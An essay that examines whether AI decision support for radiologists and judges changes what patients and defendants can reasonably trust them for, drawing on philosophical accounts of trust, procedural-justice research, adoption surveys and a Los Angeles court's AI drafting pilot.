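# How Automated Decision Support Changes Trust Between Decision-Makers and the People They Decide About

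## Decisions about people made with a machine's advice

Decision support is software that gives a score, suggestion, summary or draft to a person with authority over someone else's case, who then makes the decision. Hospitals use it to read scans, courts to decide on bail, and welfare offices to sort claims. Long before computers, professionals in these places relied on outside sources such as laboratory tests, colleagues' opinions and probation officers' reports. Philosophers, lawyers and medical researchers disagree about whether a machine's advice is just another such source, or whether it changes what a patient or defendant can reasonably trust a doctor or judge to do.

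Each such decision involves two people and a machine. The decision-maker, such as a doctor, judge or benefits official, has the authority to decide. The affected person is the patient, defendant or claimant the decision is about. Only the decision-maker uses the machine. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* that patients do not use these systems themselves but live with the resulting decisions. Most affected people never see the machine's output, and many do not know it exists.

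Suppose a woman of fifty-five has a routine mammogram, an X-ray of the breast that can show cancer early. A radiologist she will never meet opens the images. Next to them, a program displays "probably benign", which normally means another scan in six months and no biopsy. The category comes from the standard scale radiologists use for their own reports, which runs from "negative" to "highly suggestive of malignancy". The radiologist studies the images, decides whether to agree with the program, and signs the report. The woman gets a letter with the result.

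Suppose the police have arrested a man for burglary, and a judge must decide whether he waits for his trial at home or in jail. The file holds the charge, his criminal record and a risk score of four out of six, which estimates how likely he is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Software computed the score from a few facts, such as his age and the hearings he has missed. The judge listens to the prosecutor and the defence lawyer for a few minutes, then rules. The man may hear his lawyer mention the score, but he is unlikely to know how it was calculated.

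### Where decision support begins and ends

In a fully automated decision, the software's output takes effect without anyone deciding the individual case, as when a speed camera triggers a fine. The driver can complain to an office only after the fine is issued. With decision support, a person does decide, at least formally. How much that person's choice matters in practice is an empirical question, because people sometimes adopt a machine's output without adequate checking, which psychologists call automation bias. A judge who ordered detention for every defendant with a score above three would be a poor decision-maker, but still a decision-maker by the definition used here.

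A plain instrument, such as a thermometer, is at the opposite end. It measures one physical quantity. The doctor knows what that quantity is, can repeat the reading with a second thermometer, and works out for herself what 39 degrees means in this patient. Most decision support instead draws an inference about one person from the cases of many others. FMH (2025), the Swiss medical association, describes AI-based systems for doctors as software that learns patterns and features from large amounts of data, relates them to one another and works with probabilities. The category beside the mammogram is based on a great many earlier mammograms of other women, and repeating a measurement would not confirm it. Even risk scores that involve no machine learning, and that a clerk could add up by hand from a table of points, apply the record of past defendants to a new one.

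There is no sharp line between decision support software and measuring instruments. A program that measures the thickness of a nerve in an eye scan does little more than a very good ruler would. Software may change the relationship between doctor and patient as it takes over more of the work of getting from evidence to conclusion, and researchers have terms for how much of that work it does.

### What the machine supplies, and when

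Schaffernak and colleagues separate descriptive from diagnostic support. Descriptive support highlights or measures something in the case, such as a suspicious region, a biomarker or a change over time. The doctor still has to combine the findings, weigh the circumstances and form a judgment. Diagnostic support proposes a conclusion, such as a preliminary diagnosis or a treatment. In the eye-clinic scenarios the team wrote with ophthalmologists, the descriptive program highlighted features in pictures of the retina, and the diagnostic program also suggested a diagnosis. In both, the doctor made the final diagnosis and decided what to advise.

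A program that drew a circle around a cluster of white specks on the mammogram would be descriptive. The category "probably benign" is diagnostic, because it is what the radiologist has to put in the report. Bail fits the scheme less neatly. A list of the hearings the man has missed is descriptive. The risk score goes further by estimating whether he will come back, which the judge must also assess, but it doesn't specify how much risk justifies jail. Some courts add a chart that turns each score into a recommendation, such as release with weekly reporting, which makes the support fully diagnostic.

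When the machine's output appears matters as well as what it contains. In concurrent use, the decision-maker sees the output together with the case. In sequential use, the decision-maker sees it only after forming a view. The program could show the radiologist its category from the start, or hold it back until she has entered her own. Bail scores usually come with the file, so their use is concurrent. Schaffernak and colleagues report a worry among researchers that clinicians who see the advice and the evidence together are less likely to form their own assessment and more likely to follow bad advice. Sequential use ensures only that the decision-maker first forms an independent view. A radiologist can still abandon hers when the program's output differs from it.

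A machine can offer a diagnostic suggestion or a descriptive highlight, and either can arrive early or late. A finding about one of these four basic arrangements may not apply to another.

### Risk scores and language assistants

The kind of software also matters. Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges*, a set of guidelines for American judges, distinguishes AI in general, which often classifies or predicts, from generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound in response to a request. Risk-scoring tools classify or predict. The assistants that doctors and judges have started using in the past few years are mostly large language models (LLMs), generative AI systems trained on text that answer questions and write drafts in ordinary language.

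A risk score estimates one thing, chosen in advance, and the same facts always produce the same score. Researchers can therefore compare thousands of scores with what the defendants later did. They cannot check a single score this way, because a defendant's appearance at trial does not prove that his risk score was wrong. A decision-maker can ask an LLM assistant for many kinds of help, so its role can change from one request to the next. In *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, Wu describes how Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uses AI. Before a hearing, Rodriguez gives the court filings to a tool that produces a timeline of the case, which would take his clerks up to an hour. He may also ask it for questions to put to a lawyer or for weak points in a plaintiff's argument. He sometimes has it draft the ruling in fields he knows well, after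 he has decided the case.

The timeline is clearly descriptive. The draft comes after the decision, so it is more like a template than advice, though some judges discover that they were wrong while writing out the reasons for a ruling. Another of Rodriguez's examples is harder to classify. In a hypothetical age discrimination case, he would upload all the evidence and ask the tool to identify statements that appear discriminatory. This resembles a request to highlight passages, but whether a remark appears discriminatory is close to what the court has to decide, and the judge may never see a remark that the tool does not flag.

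Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, distinguishes two kinds of mistake made by legal AI. A reader can look up an invented case or a misquotation, but can find a missed precedent or an omitted fact only by redoing the work that the tool was supposed to save. Wu reports that two federal judges, in Mississippi and New Jersey, issued documents containing nonexistent cases or false quotations. They later corrected the documents and attributed the errors to an intern and a clerk who had used AI. An advisory committee of the New York courts, whose guidance Williams analyses, tells judges that they may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. This rule is easy to apply to a finished ruling that needs typing up. It is harder to apply to the search for discriminatory remarks, because sorting the evidence already takes some judgment.

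### How common such support is

The best figures for courts come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026). In December 2025 they wrote to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active US federal judges in four types of court, and 112 responded. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, 22.4% used one daily or weekly, and 38.4% had never used any. Linna said in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) that, to the team's knowledge, this was the first study of federal judges' AI use based on a random sample.

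Few judges used AI to inform or make decisions. Of the 110 who answered a question about what they used it for, 30.0% used it for legal research and 15.5% to review documents. Five judges (4.5%) chose "inform decisions" and two (1.8%) chose "make decisions".

LawNext, a legal technology news site, puts the margin of error for the survey's overall results at about nine percentage points either way, and judges with strong feelings about AI may have been more or less willing to reply. Fifteen judges who said they did not use AI in their work had, two questions earlier, reported using one of the tools. Jaitley and colleagues also did not define "inform decisions", so a judge who found the governing precedent through an AI search may have ticked only "legal research", even though the tool arguably informed the decision. When the team grouped the answers itself and counted preparing questions for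 a hearing as part of decision making, the share rose to 10.9%. Judges also reported somewhat more use by their staff than by themselves, and a few said they did not know what their staff used.

The survey did not cover risk scores like those in the bail example. All twelve tools it listed were general chatbots or legal research and drafting products, so a judge who sees a risk score at every bail hearing could truthfully answer "never". The survey also left out state judges, who handle most American criminal cases.

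The nearest equivalent for doctors is the Commonwealth Fund's survey of primary care doctors in ten countries, which ran from March to September 2025. Dorn (2026), in *Ärztinnen und Ärzte in der Grundversorgung*, an analysis for the Swiss Health Observatory, gives the share who use AI in each country. The share is highest in New Zealand (50.7%), followed by Canada (42.8%), the Netherlands (41.8%) and the United States (37.5%). It is just under 30% in Australia, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and between 15% and 19% in France, Switzerland and Germany. The Swiss part matches the judges' survey in design and is larger. Dorn reports that 1,313 of 3,900 randomly selected doctors took part. Quality varies in the other countries, where Dorn lists response rates from 5.6% in France to 42.0% in the United States. A separate poll supports the British figure. Nuffield Trust's *AI* reports that 28% of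 2,108 British general practitioners used AI in clinical practice in the summer of 2025.

These percentages include much AI use that has little to do with making decisions. C.D. Howe Institute (2026), which gives slightly higher totals from the same ten-country survey, counts clinical, administrative and other tasks together. It finds that Canadian doctors are keen on scribes, which record a consultation and write the note, but are less likely than doctors in other countries to use AI for clinical decision support.

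The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gives a more detailed breakdown, based on responses from 1,692 American doctors of all specialties in January and February 2026. Of those asked about their own practice, 72% used AI for at least one of seventeen listed purposes. The most common was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Assistive diagnosis, the use closest to the mammogram example, was at 17%, up from 12%. The doctors took part voluntarily, and the association doesn't mention random sampling, so AI enthusiasts may be over-represented. That may help to explain why the 72% figure is nearly double the Commonwealth Fund's for the United States, although the Fund surveyed only primary care doctors, and did so earlier.

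Much of doctors' use of AI for diagnosis happens outside any system that a hospital has bought. In *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence*, a survey of 1,005 British general practitioners, a quarter used generative AI in clinical practice. Of those users, 27%, or about 7% of the whole sample, had it suggest possible diagnoses. In *Perceptions, knowledge and adoption of artificial intelligence in rheumatology*, 66% of the 173 people who answered the question on tools used LLMs, and 2% used purpose-built decision support. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German study, found that the trainee doctors interviewed used AI mainly as a personal aid, most often to explore possible diagnoses in unclear cases. Official counts of installed decision support would miss all of this use, and patients are most likely unaware of it.

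### The question

Automated decision support raises two questions about trust. The descriptive question, which surveys and experiments can answer, is whether people's trust in a decision-maker changes when they learn that a machine had a part in a decision about them. The normative question is whether the machine's involvement changes what they have reason to trust the decision-maker for, which can happen even if they never learn of it. In both questions, trust includes holding someone to a commitment as well as expecting them to perform well, so a failure can count as betrayal.

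The two halves can have different answers. The woman might lose confidence in a radiologist who reads mammograms better with the program than without it. The man might go on believing that the judge weighed his case when she had only looked at the four. Both halves are about trust in the person who decides, not in the software. The woman and the man may have no opinion of the program, and they will hold the radiologist and the judge responsible if the decision turns out to be wrong.

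## What it means to trust a doctor or a judge

Philosophers separate trust from reliance by whether a person who is let down has a grievance. To rely on something is to plan on its working as needed. A woman who arrives for a mammogram relies on the X-ray machine, and if it has broken down that morning, she has wasted a trip. She has a grievance, though, if the radiologist signs the report without opening the images, even if the report happens to be right. Katherine Hawley, in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), gives the example of a tent. Campers rely on it to keep them dry, and if it leaks they have no reason to resent it, though they may well resent the person who promised to mend it.

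People can rely on other people in this thin way too. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the essay that started much of the modern debate, recalls that Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them without letting them down. Hawley takes her lunch break when the headteacher next door sends the children out at midday, but the headteacher would not show herself untrustworthy by keeping them indoors. *Too much medicine* points out that a patient with no good alternative may also rely on a doctor reluctantly, without trusting him.

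To tell trust from reliance, we can ask what reaction would make sense if the other person failed. It makes sense to feel betrayed, or at least let down, by someone we trusted, but only disappointed if we merely relied on them. There are exceptions, such as parents who lend a teenager the car half expecting trouble because they hope that trust will teach responsibility, but people rarely trust a surgeon or a judge for that kind of reason.

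The betrayal test distinguishes trust from reliance but doesn't explain the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers think trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. A minority think no extra factor is needed, and that we trust people whenever we think the risk of relying on them is low. Critics reply that on this view, trusting a doctor is the same as relying on her, which leaves unexplained why the woman would feel wronged. Which factor we choose also affects whether anyone can trust a machine.

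### Goodwill, commitment and evidence

Baier thinks trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other person's goodwill. If someone has poisoned food in the local shop, customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there because they count on new security guards to deter the poisoner, even though they no longer trust the people around them. They may count on the shopkeeper's desire for profit to make him careful, and also trust him to want them unharmed. As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as accepting that another person could harm you through ill will or indifference, while not expecting her to.

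A surgeon may feel nothing for her patients and still operate superbly, because she is proud of her results and afraid of lawsuits. On Baier's account, her patients have good reason to rely on her, but if they trust her, they are mistaken about her motives. Her pride protects patients only where someone counts the results, and her fear protects them only where someone might sue. Baier points out that surgeons and plumbers must decide for themselves how to put things right, and that a negligent one can pass off the damage as an honest mistake. When nobody would discover the negligence, a professional's concern for the patient may be the only protection.

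The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects objections to goodwill accounts of trust, citing Onora O'Neill, among others, for the point that we seem to trust strangers without assuming that they wish us well. A confidence trickster also relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Karen Jones once defended a goodwill account but gave it up because "goodwill" either means friendly feeling, which is too much to ask, or also covers conscientiousness, in which case it becomes a label for any decent motive. The radiologist has never met the woman and may read dozens of sets of images that day, so she can hardly feel warmly about each patient. If reading the images conscientiously counts as goodwill, the word adds little to saying that she does her job properly.

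In Hawley's own account, trusting someone to do something means believing that she has a commitment to do it and that she will. The commitment may come from a promise or a role, and she may not have wanted it. It also doesn't have to be her reason for acting. Hawley imagines a partner who has come to rely on her to cook dinner every night. If she never committed to doing so, and he knows it, she doesn't betray him by not cooking. Distrusting someone means believing that she has a commitment but declining to rely on her to meet it. This explains how we can distrust a careless person who bears us no ill will.

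On this view, the cold surgeon is trustworthy if she does what surgeons commit themselves to doing. So is a judge who dislikes burglars but gives each one a scrupulous hearing. This seems right for people who hold an office. A defendant cannot find out how the judge feels about him, so it would be odd if his trust depended on it.

The commitment account has its own difficulties. Andrew Kirton describes a navy veteran whose ship had sunk. The rescuers had orders to save officers first, although the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats and the enlisted men were struggling in the water. The veteran trusted the rescuers to ignore their orders, and felt betrayed when they obeyed. A patient might likewise trust her doctor to break a hospital rule that would harm her. Hawley's defenders could answer that rescuers and doctors have more than one commitment, and that the veteran expected his rescuers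 to keep the more important one. But this answer makes it harder to say in advance what anyone has committed to. A related problem, raised in the encyclopedia, is that implicit and unwelcome commitments tell us little about what a person will do.

O'Neill, a British philosopher who has written at length on medicine, is more concerned with where people should place trust than with what trust is. In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she argues that people have to judge trustworthiness, and that trust is their response to it. In a passage of the talk that *Investigating Public trust in Expert Knowledge* quotes, she called "more trust" a stupid aim, because people can trust the wrong person. The sensible aim is more trust in the trustworthy. For that, as REF's *O'Neill 1* quotes her, people need some sense of others' competence, honesty and reliability "in the relevant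 matters". A surgeon can meet this standard without being warm, but on O'Neill's account the patient needs evidence about this particular surgeon and this operation.

O'Neill (2002) traces the history of that demand in *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics*. Critics of traditional medicine said that patients trusted their doctors much as small children trust their parents, because they had no alternative, and that they could not tell good doctors from bad. Reformers wanted patients to be informed and able to refuse treatment. They also got professional codes, audits and complaints procedures, which are supposed to give patients a reason to trust doctors they do not know.

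The three positions are largely compatible. Hawley's is the most useful for decision-makers, because outsiders can name the commitments that come with a role, whatever the person's motives. Baier explains why it is dangerous to depend on someone whose work you cannot check. O'Neill distinguishes being trusted from deserving trust. Trust is warranted when the decision-maker is competent and committed in the matter at hand, not merely reassuring.

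### What patients and defendants trust them to do

Hardly anyone trusts another person with everything. Baier therefore analyses trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. Other philosophers make C an action, so that A trusts B to do C. In either case, C limits what B may do as well as setting B's duties. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly he meant it, because the parents trusted him only with the child.

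For a doctor, C includes different kinds of things. *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* mentions keeping confidences, prescribing a cure and performing an operation well. It treats diagnosis separately because there the patient depends on the doctor for knowledge about her own body. Some expectations do not belong in C. Hawley (2015) argues in *Trust and distrust between patient and doctor* that healthy trust requires knowing which expectations are reasonable. A cancer patient can reasonably expect her doctor to treat her carefully, but if the cancer returns anyway, the doctor has not necessarily betrayed her.

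Of the things we trust a doctor or a judge for, competence is the easiest to measure, at least over many cases. The radiologist must be able to tell a harmless cluster of specks from a dangerous one, and the judge must know the law on bail. Competence also seems to matter morally, although *Personalized medicine, digital technology and trust* holds that medical trust concerns both competence and goodwill, and that only goodwill makes the relationship a moral one. A radiologist who knows that her skills have lapsed and keeps reading scans has wronged her patients, whatever she feels about them.

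Honesty requires more than not lying. Hawley notes that philosophers with very different theories of assertion agree that a person who asserts something takes responsibility for its truth. A radiologist who signs "probably benign" vouches for that judgment, whereas someone who blushes or talks in their sleep may reveal what they think without vouching for it. Baier adds that we trust people who have discretion not to mislead us about how they used it. A judge breaks that trust if the reasons she gives in her ruling had nothing to do with her decision, even if everything she says about the law is correct.

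Attention to the individual case is harder to define. The woman expects the radiologist to look at her images, and the man expects the judge to consider what his lawyer said about him. Both expect more than a correct answer. A judge could release the correct defendants by following a simple rule, without hearing anything about them. Attention does improve accuracy when a case is unusual, for instance when the man missed a hearing because he was in hospital. But research on courts suggests that defendants also want attention for its own sake.

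The remaining part of C is discretion. In Baier's example, even a child sent by a parent to post a letter has some, because he may find the mailbox sealed and must then do the sensible thing. A judge has far more, since bail law may require her to weigh a defendant's risk of flight against his liberty without specifying how much risk is too much. He has to trust her to decide that for the reasons the law allows, rather than to look tough before an election. Baier observes that the more discretion people have, the harder it is to say when they have failed the person who trusted them. Close monitoring would reduce that uncertainty, but past some point the person monitoring is no longer trusting.

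### The person and the institution

The woman with the mammogram will never learn much about her radiologist, so it is unclear whom she trusts. *A model of contributors to a trusting patient-physician relationship* distinguishes interpersonal trust, between two individuals, from social trust, in doctors generally or in the health system. Researchers believe that social trust affects interpersonal trust, so a patient who has lost faith in hospitals may also distrust a doctor who has given her no reason to. O'Neill describes how modern medicine has shifted from a familiar doctor towards teams of "strangers at the bedside", who work for institutions whose workings most patients cannot see.

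Can a hospital betray someone, or only the people in it? Baier's 1986 essay allowed for trust in firms and nations. According to Hawley, Baier later said that her analysis of trust in terms of goodwill did not easily fit organisations. Hawley doubts that we need the idea of a trustworthy organisation. She compares a group's official statement to a reading from a complex machine. We can hold the machine's designers, operators and maintainers responsible for accurate readings without supposing that anyone personally vouches for them. We can also resent people we cannot identify. Someone who finds graffiti on her front door resents whoever wrote it, but feels differently about the wind that blew litter into her garden.

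So the woman can trust the radiologist as "whoever reads my images". This is still trust in a person, because a particular person took on the commitment, but all her grounds for it come from the institution. She assumes that the clinic hires qualified people and checks their work. A patient who has seen the same family doctor for twenty years has other evidence, such as the time he admitted a mistake. Nearly all defendants are in the woman's position. The man meets his judge for a few minutes and has little basis for trust except what he believes about judges in general.

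### Patients and defendants compared

A patient usually chooses to see a doctor, agrees to the treatment and can go elsewhere. A defendant must appear before a judge he did not choose, who will rule whether or not he consents. The difference is easy to exaggerate, because patients' choices are limited too. O'Neill reports a sceptical view that patient autonomy amounts to a right to refuse whatever the professionals offer. A patient who can decline a biopsy may still be unable to choose her radiologist, and an unconscious patient in an emergency room cannot consent. Someone claiming a disability benefit falls in between, since he chooses to apply but only one office can pay him.

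The two relationships differ more deeply in what the decision-maker owes. In the traditional ideal O'Neill describes, a doctor has sworn a professional oath to act in the patient's best interests, and risks disgrace or disqualification if she seriously fails. She owes the patient a kind of loyalty. In a courtroom, the defendant's own lawyer has the role most like the doctor's. The judge owes the defendant impartiality and a hearing, and if she were loyal to him as a doctor is to a patient, she would wrong the victim and everyone else with a stake in the case.

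A patient and a defendant can therefore learn different things from a bad result. If treatment leaves a patient worse off, something has gone wrong, though perhaps nobody is to blame. But a judge who sends a defendant to jail may have done exactly what she should. He can't infer from the outcome that she failed him, and he may never know whether another judge would have let him go, so he can only assess her by how she reached the decision.

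Since at least the 1980s, the psychologist Tom Tyler has studied how people judge the process used to make decisions about them. *What is Procedural Justice?* (Tyler, 1988) drew on interviews with 652 citizens who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. His later summary in *Court Review*'s *Special Issue on Procedural Fairness* (2008) lists four things people want from a court. The first is voice, a chance to tell their side before the decision. The second is neutrality, which means that the judge applies the same rules to everyone and explains how. The third is respect for themselves and their rights. The fourth is trust, by which Tyler means a belief that the judge is sincere and trying to do right by the people involved.

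Tyler illustrates the importance of voice, neutrality, trust and respect with a study of white, Hispanic and African-American residents of Los Angeles and Oakland. The main predictor of whether people accepted a court's decision was how fair they thought its procedures were. With other factors held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived fairness went with a rise of 0.68 standard deviations in willingness to accept the decision. Voice, the feeling of having had one's say, had the largest total influence on perceived fairness (0.55), followed by neutrality (0.49), trust (0.30) and respect (0.28). The influence of voice was indirect, in that people who felt they had had their say also thought the judge more neutral, respectful and sincere. Whether people had won had no direct influence on how fair they thought the procedures were.

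These figures come from people describing their own experience, and someone who has accepted a ruling may remember the hearing as fairer than it was. But Tyler also cites experiments by John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, in which participants accepted a judge's decision more readily after a fair procedure, whatever the outcome. In other studies he cites, researchers interviewed people before and after they dealt with legal authorities. Some came away with more trust despite an unfavourable decision, as long as the authority had treated them fairly. Writing in the same issue, Brian Bornstein and Hannah Dietrich give procedure less priority and urge courts to consider the fairness of outcomes as well.

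The results complicate the case for Hawley's account. Tyler's "trust" is close to Baier's goodwill, and defendants apparently look for it in judges who owe them no loyalty. *How do the courts create popular legitimacy* reports that whether the public sees courts as legitimate depends most on whether judges seem trustworthy and concerned about people, and less on whether they let people tell their side and stay neutral. Tyler's California figures rank these factors differently, but they concern perceived fairness rather than legitimacy. Perhaps people want a judge to care about getting their case right, which she can do and still rule against them. Or they may treat signs of concern as evidence that she will meet her commitments, since they have so little other evidence.

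However, procedural justice research measures perceptions. A judge who nods thoughtfully through the lawyer's argument and then rules as she had already decided to might score very well. She would have gained trust that she did not deserve, which is what O'Neill warns about.

It makes sense to ask what a defendant could reasonably trust a judge for, even if he trusts her for nothing. Baier defines trust as accepted vulnerability, and the man arrested for burglary has accepted nothing. But Baier's central example of trust between unequals is an infant's trust in its parents, and infants choose neither their parents nor their dependence. She does deny that total dependence produces trust by itself, and notes that some believers curse God and some infants resist the adults who feed them. A defendant may likewise trust the judge, distrust her or do neither, but he must rely on her in any case.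 The judge's commitment to hear him and to decide by the law doesn't depend on his attitude. If she took a bribe to detain him, or tossed a coin, he would have been wronged and not just unlucky, whether or not he had trusted her.

### Two hard cases

A doctor's diagnoses can be almost always right even if she never looks at the patient. Radiologists work this way, and patients accept this because a radiologist has only agreed to examine the images. A family doctor might also stare at his screen throughout an appointment while listening closely and reading every result. His patient may find him rude and may not come back, but he has attended to her case.

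Most routine mammograms show no cancer, so a radiologist who signed every report "negative" without opening a file would be right about the great majority of women. Those women would still have reason to feel betrayed if they found out. On Hawley's account, this is because the radiologist had committed to reading the images and did not. Baier would add that someone who gambles like this with other people's lives is indifferent to them. By O'Neill's standard, the radiologist is also dishonest, because by signing each report she tells the woman that a doctor has examined her images.

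Suppose instead that a doctor could be right about every patient without examining any of them, and said so openly. A patient who agreed to this could not complain of deception or a broken promise. On Hawley's account she would have no grounds for feeling betrayed, but on Baier's that would still depend on whether the doctor cared what happened to her. Most patients would probably accept the arrangement for a throat infection. But it is hard to see how a doctor could be right about whether to continue chemotherapy without asking the patient, because the right answer depends partly on what she wants from the time she has left.

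The second case is a defendant who fears a fair judge. If he fears jail, his fear is consistent with trusting the judge. He can expect the judge to listen and apply the law correctly and still dread the result, much as a patient can trust her surgeon and be terrified of the operation.

He may instead be afraid of the judge herself, because he has heard that she is harsh or because courts have mistreated people he knows. He then distrusts her but has to rely on her anyway. She is in fact fair, so his distrust is mistaken, but it may be reasonable given what he knows. David Rottman writes in *Court Review* that in opinion surveys, members of minority groups, especially African-Americans, consistently express less trust in judges than white people do. He adds that the gap becomes statistically insignificant once researchers account for how fair people think the courts' procedures are. The judge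 can't change how other courts treated the man's acquaintances, but she can let the man speak and tell him which facts persuaded her and why. If she makes the same ruling without doing this, she is just as impartial, but he has no way of knowing it.

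## The view that the machine is only one more intermediary

Radiologists rely on technicians to take mammograms, and judges rely on police officers and court staff to gather the facts in a defendant's file. The patient or defendant meets few of these people. On the intermediary view, software that reads scans or scores defendants adds one more link between the evidence and the decision, and the affected person has the same reasons as before to trust the person who decides.

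The argument runs as follows:

1. Decision-makers have always depended on others, including laboratories, radiologists, textbooks, law clerks and the probation officers who report on defendants.
2. The affected person trusts the decision-maker to choose these sources and to weigh what they supply.
3. A decision-maker who consults a machine still makes the final judgment.
4. So a machine lengthens the chain of sources but leaves the trust between the two people intact.

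This view concerns what people have reason to trust, so it can be true even if patients are upset to learn about the software. A defender would say that these patients have no more cause for alarm than if they had learned which laboratory tested their blood. Hardly anyone disputes that decision-makers have always had help. It is harder to show that they choose and weigh a machine's output as they do other sources, and that the final judgment remains theirs.

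### Tools, textbooks and developers

In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020), Joshua Hatherley concedes that AI will probably have little effect on trust between patients and doctors if doctors adopt it as "merely another tool", like a stethoscope or a thermometer. Patients would rely on the tool to be accurate, and would trust the doctor who interprets it. Hatherley still argues that AI threatens this trust, because he expects doctors to defer to machines that outperform them. A Council of Europe report on AI and the doctor-patient relationship similarly suggests that the effect may prove minimal if AI only complements the expertise of professionals who owe duties to their patients. But it calls the overall impact highly uncertain, and harder to predict if AI heavily augments or replaces that expertise.

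Hatherley comes closer to the intermediary view in a later paper, *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2024). He borrows a comparison from the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen, who lists things that already shape a doctor's advice, such as half-remembered lectures, the habits of the doctors she trained with, recent journal articles and the results of her last thirty patients. She doesn't have to tell a patient about all of these, and Hatherley sees no reason to treat software differently.

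Some critics object that software brings hidden values into medical decisions. DreaMed Advisor Pro, for example, recommends insulin doses that control blood sugar but can raise the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, which some patients would rather avoid. Hatherley replies that a textbook with the same priority contains the same value judgment, and that doctors differ in how much evidence they require before they diagnose a disease. He thinks the threat to patients' choices is negligible as long as the software only assists and the doctor knows which values it contains and discusses the options with the patient.

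Justia Verdict's *Is informed consent necessary when artificial intelligence is used for patient care* (2024) rejects the comparison, at least with journal articles. An article reports what happened to a group of patients, and the doctor has to work out whether it applies to the patient in front of her. Diagnostic software offers a conclusion about that patient. But so does a pathologist's report on a biopsy, and doctors have relied on those for generations. The difference therefore sets diagnostic software apart from articles and textbooks, but it doesn't rule out the comparison with human specialists.

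The philosopher Philip Nickel has examined in more detail whom a doctor trusts when she uses such software. Several philosophers say we can rely on software but not trust it, since it has no goodwill and cannot take on an obligation. Nickel thinks a doctor can go beyond relying on it and give it discretionary authority, the authority to settle a question that fixed rules leave open. In his example, a doctor who once used her own judgment to decide whether a frail patient should have a certain treatment now decides largely by a colour-coded risk score that her hospital has adopted. She predicts that the score will be accurate, and she also thinks it ought to be, because that is what the software is for.

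Software can't owe her anything, so Nickel assigns the obligation to the people who developed and deployed it. They invited her to depend on it, and in the version of the account he sketches, they use it to exercise the authority she has given up. She has never met them, but he doesn't think this rules out trust. Someone stuck at home in quarantine, for example, can come to trust whoever delivers her parcels without knowing whether it is one person or several.

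In Nickel's account, trust is always between people. The patient trusts the doctor, and the doctor trusts the developers. This supports the intermediary view and fits Hawley's point that we can hold a machine's designers and operators responsible for its readings. But it makes it harder to claim that the decision-maker keeps the final judgment, because the doctor in Nickel's example has handed over a question she used to answer herself. Nickel thinks this can be reasonable if she has good grounds for it and the software's authority stays within proper limits, which it can exceed through automation bias, for example. So even if all the trust is between people, the doctor may decide less than the patient supposes.

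### The Los Angeles court and its law clerks

In February 2026 the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, began a pilot of Learned Hand, a drafting tool for judges sold by a company of the same name. According to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026), the tool combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Six judges and their research attorneys use it mainly to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, which show how a judge is inclined to decide.

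The court defends the tool by comparing it with human assistants. Court spokesman Rob Oftring Jr. says in the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* that research attorneys and law clerks have long helped judges with summaries, research, analysis and drafts, and that this help does not supplant the judge's independent role. The court requires judges to review and edit a draft before they adopt it. It also told CalMatters that it evaluates the tool by the standards it applies to clerks and research attorneys, such as accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing.

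The comparison between decision software and a law clerk is strong. A clerk, often a recent graduate, may read the filings before the judge does, recommend an outcome and write the first draft of the ruling. The parties usually never meet the clerk, but few would feel betrayed to learn that one was involved, because they expect the judge to have help and to take responsibility for the result. If a judge may sign a ruling that a clerk drafted, it is not obvious why she may not sign one that software drafted, provided she checks both equally carefully.

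Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, told the Los Angeles Times that even a clerk's proposed ruling "greatly influences" the judge if it arrives before she has taken a position. A judge outside the pilot, who spoke anonymously, similarly said that even a judge who rejects a draft written by software may keep using it as a reference point. Hochman sees a use for AI in repetitive work, such as civil motions that repeatedly cite the same cases, but he objects to having it generate rulings.

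In reply, he accepts the comparison with clerks but draws the opposite conclusion. If clerks' drafts already sway judges, software's resemblance to a clerk can't show that a judge's decision remains her own. A defender of the tool could answer that the worry about early drafts applies to all delegation and doesn't make software worse than a clerk. That would technically save the conclusion that the machine leaves trust as it was, but the defender would have to admit that litigants were already trusting judges to be more independent than they were, which is hardly what the court's spokesman meant.

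Hochman also objects to AI in particular. He told CalMatters that the only thing he was sure of was that it hadn't gone to law school. He hesitates to trust it to analyse a case and reach conclusions, largely because he doesn't know all the inputs it uses.

The court's assurances are also hard to reconcile with what the tool does. In a press release from Learned Hand, David Slayton, the court's executive officer, says that generative AI will not make judicial decisions and that the court is exploring it only for "administrative or research support". The same release lists drafting among the tool's functions. A tentative ruling proposes the outcome of a motion, so drafting one is diagnostic support in the full sense, even if the judge later rewrites every sentence.

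### Does trust pass along a chain?

The intermediary view seems to depend on trust being transitive, so that if a patient trusts her doctor, and her doctor trusts a program, the patient has reason to trust the program too. In *The Topology of Communities of Trust*, Mark Alfano sets out when trust is transitive. One person vicariously trusts another through a go-between if she trusts the go-between in some matter, the go-between trusts the other person in the same matter, and she trusts the go-between's judgment about whom to trust in it. Alfano is writing about people, but his conditions fit the mammogram case if we read "trusts" as "relies on" for the program. The woman must trust the radiologist to read scans, the radiologist must rely on the program, and the woman must trust the radiologist to judge which programs are reliable.

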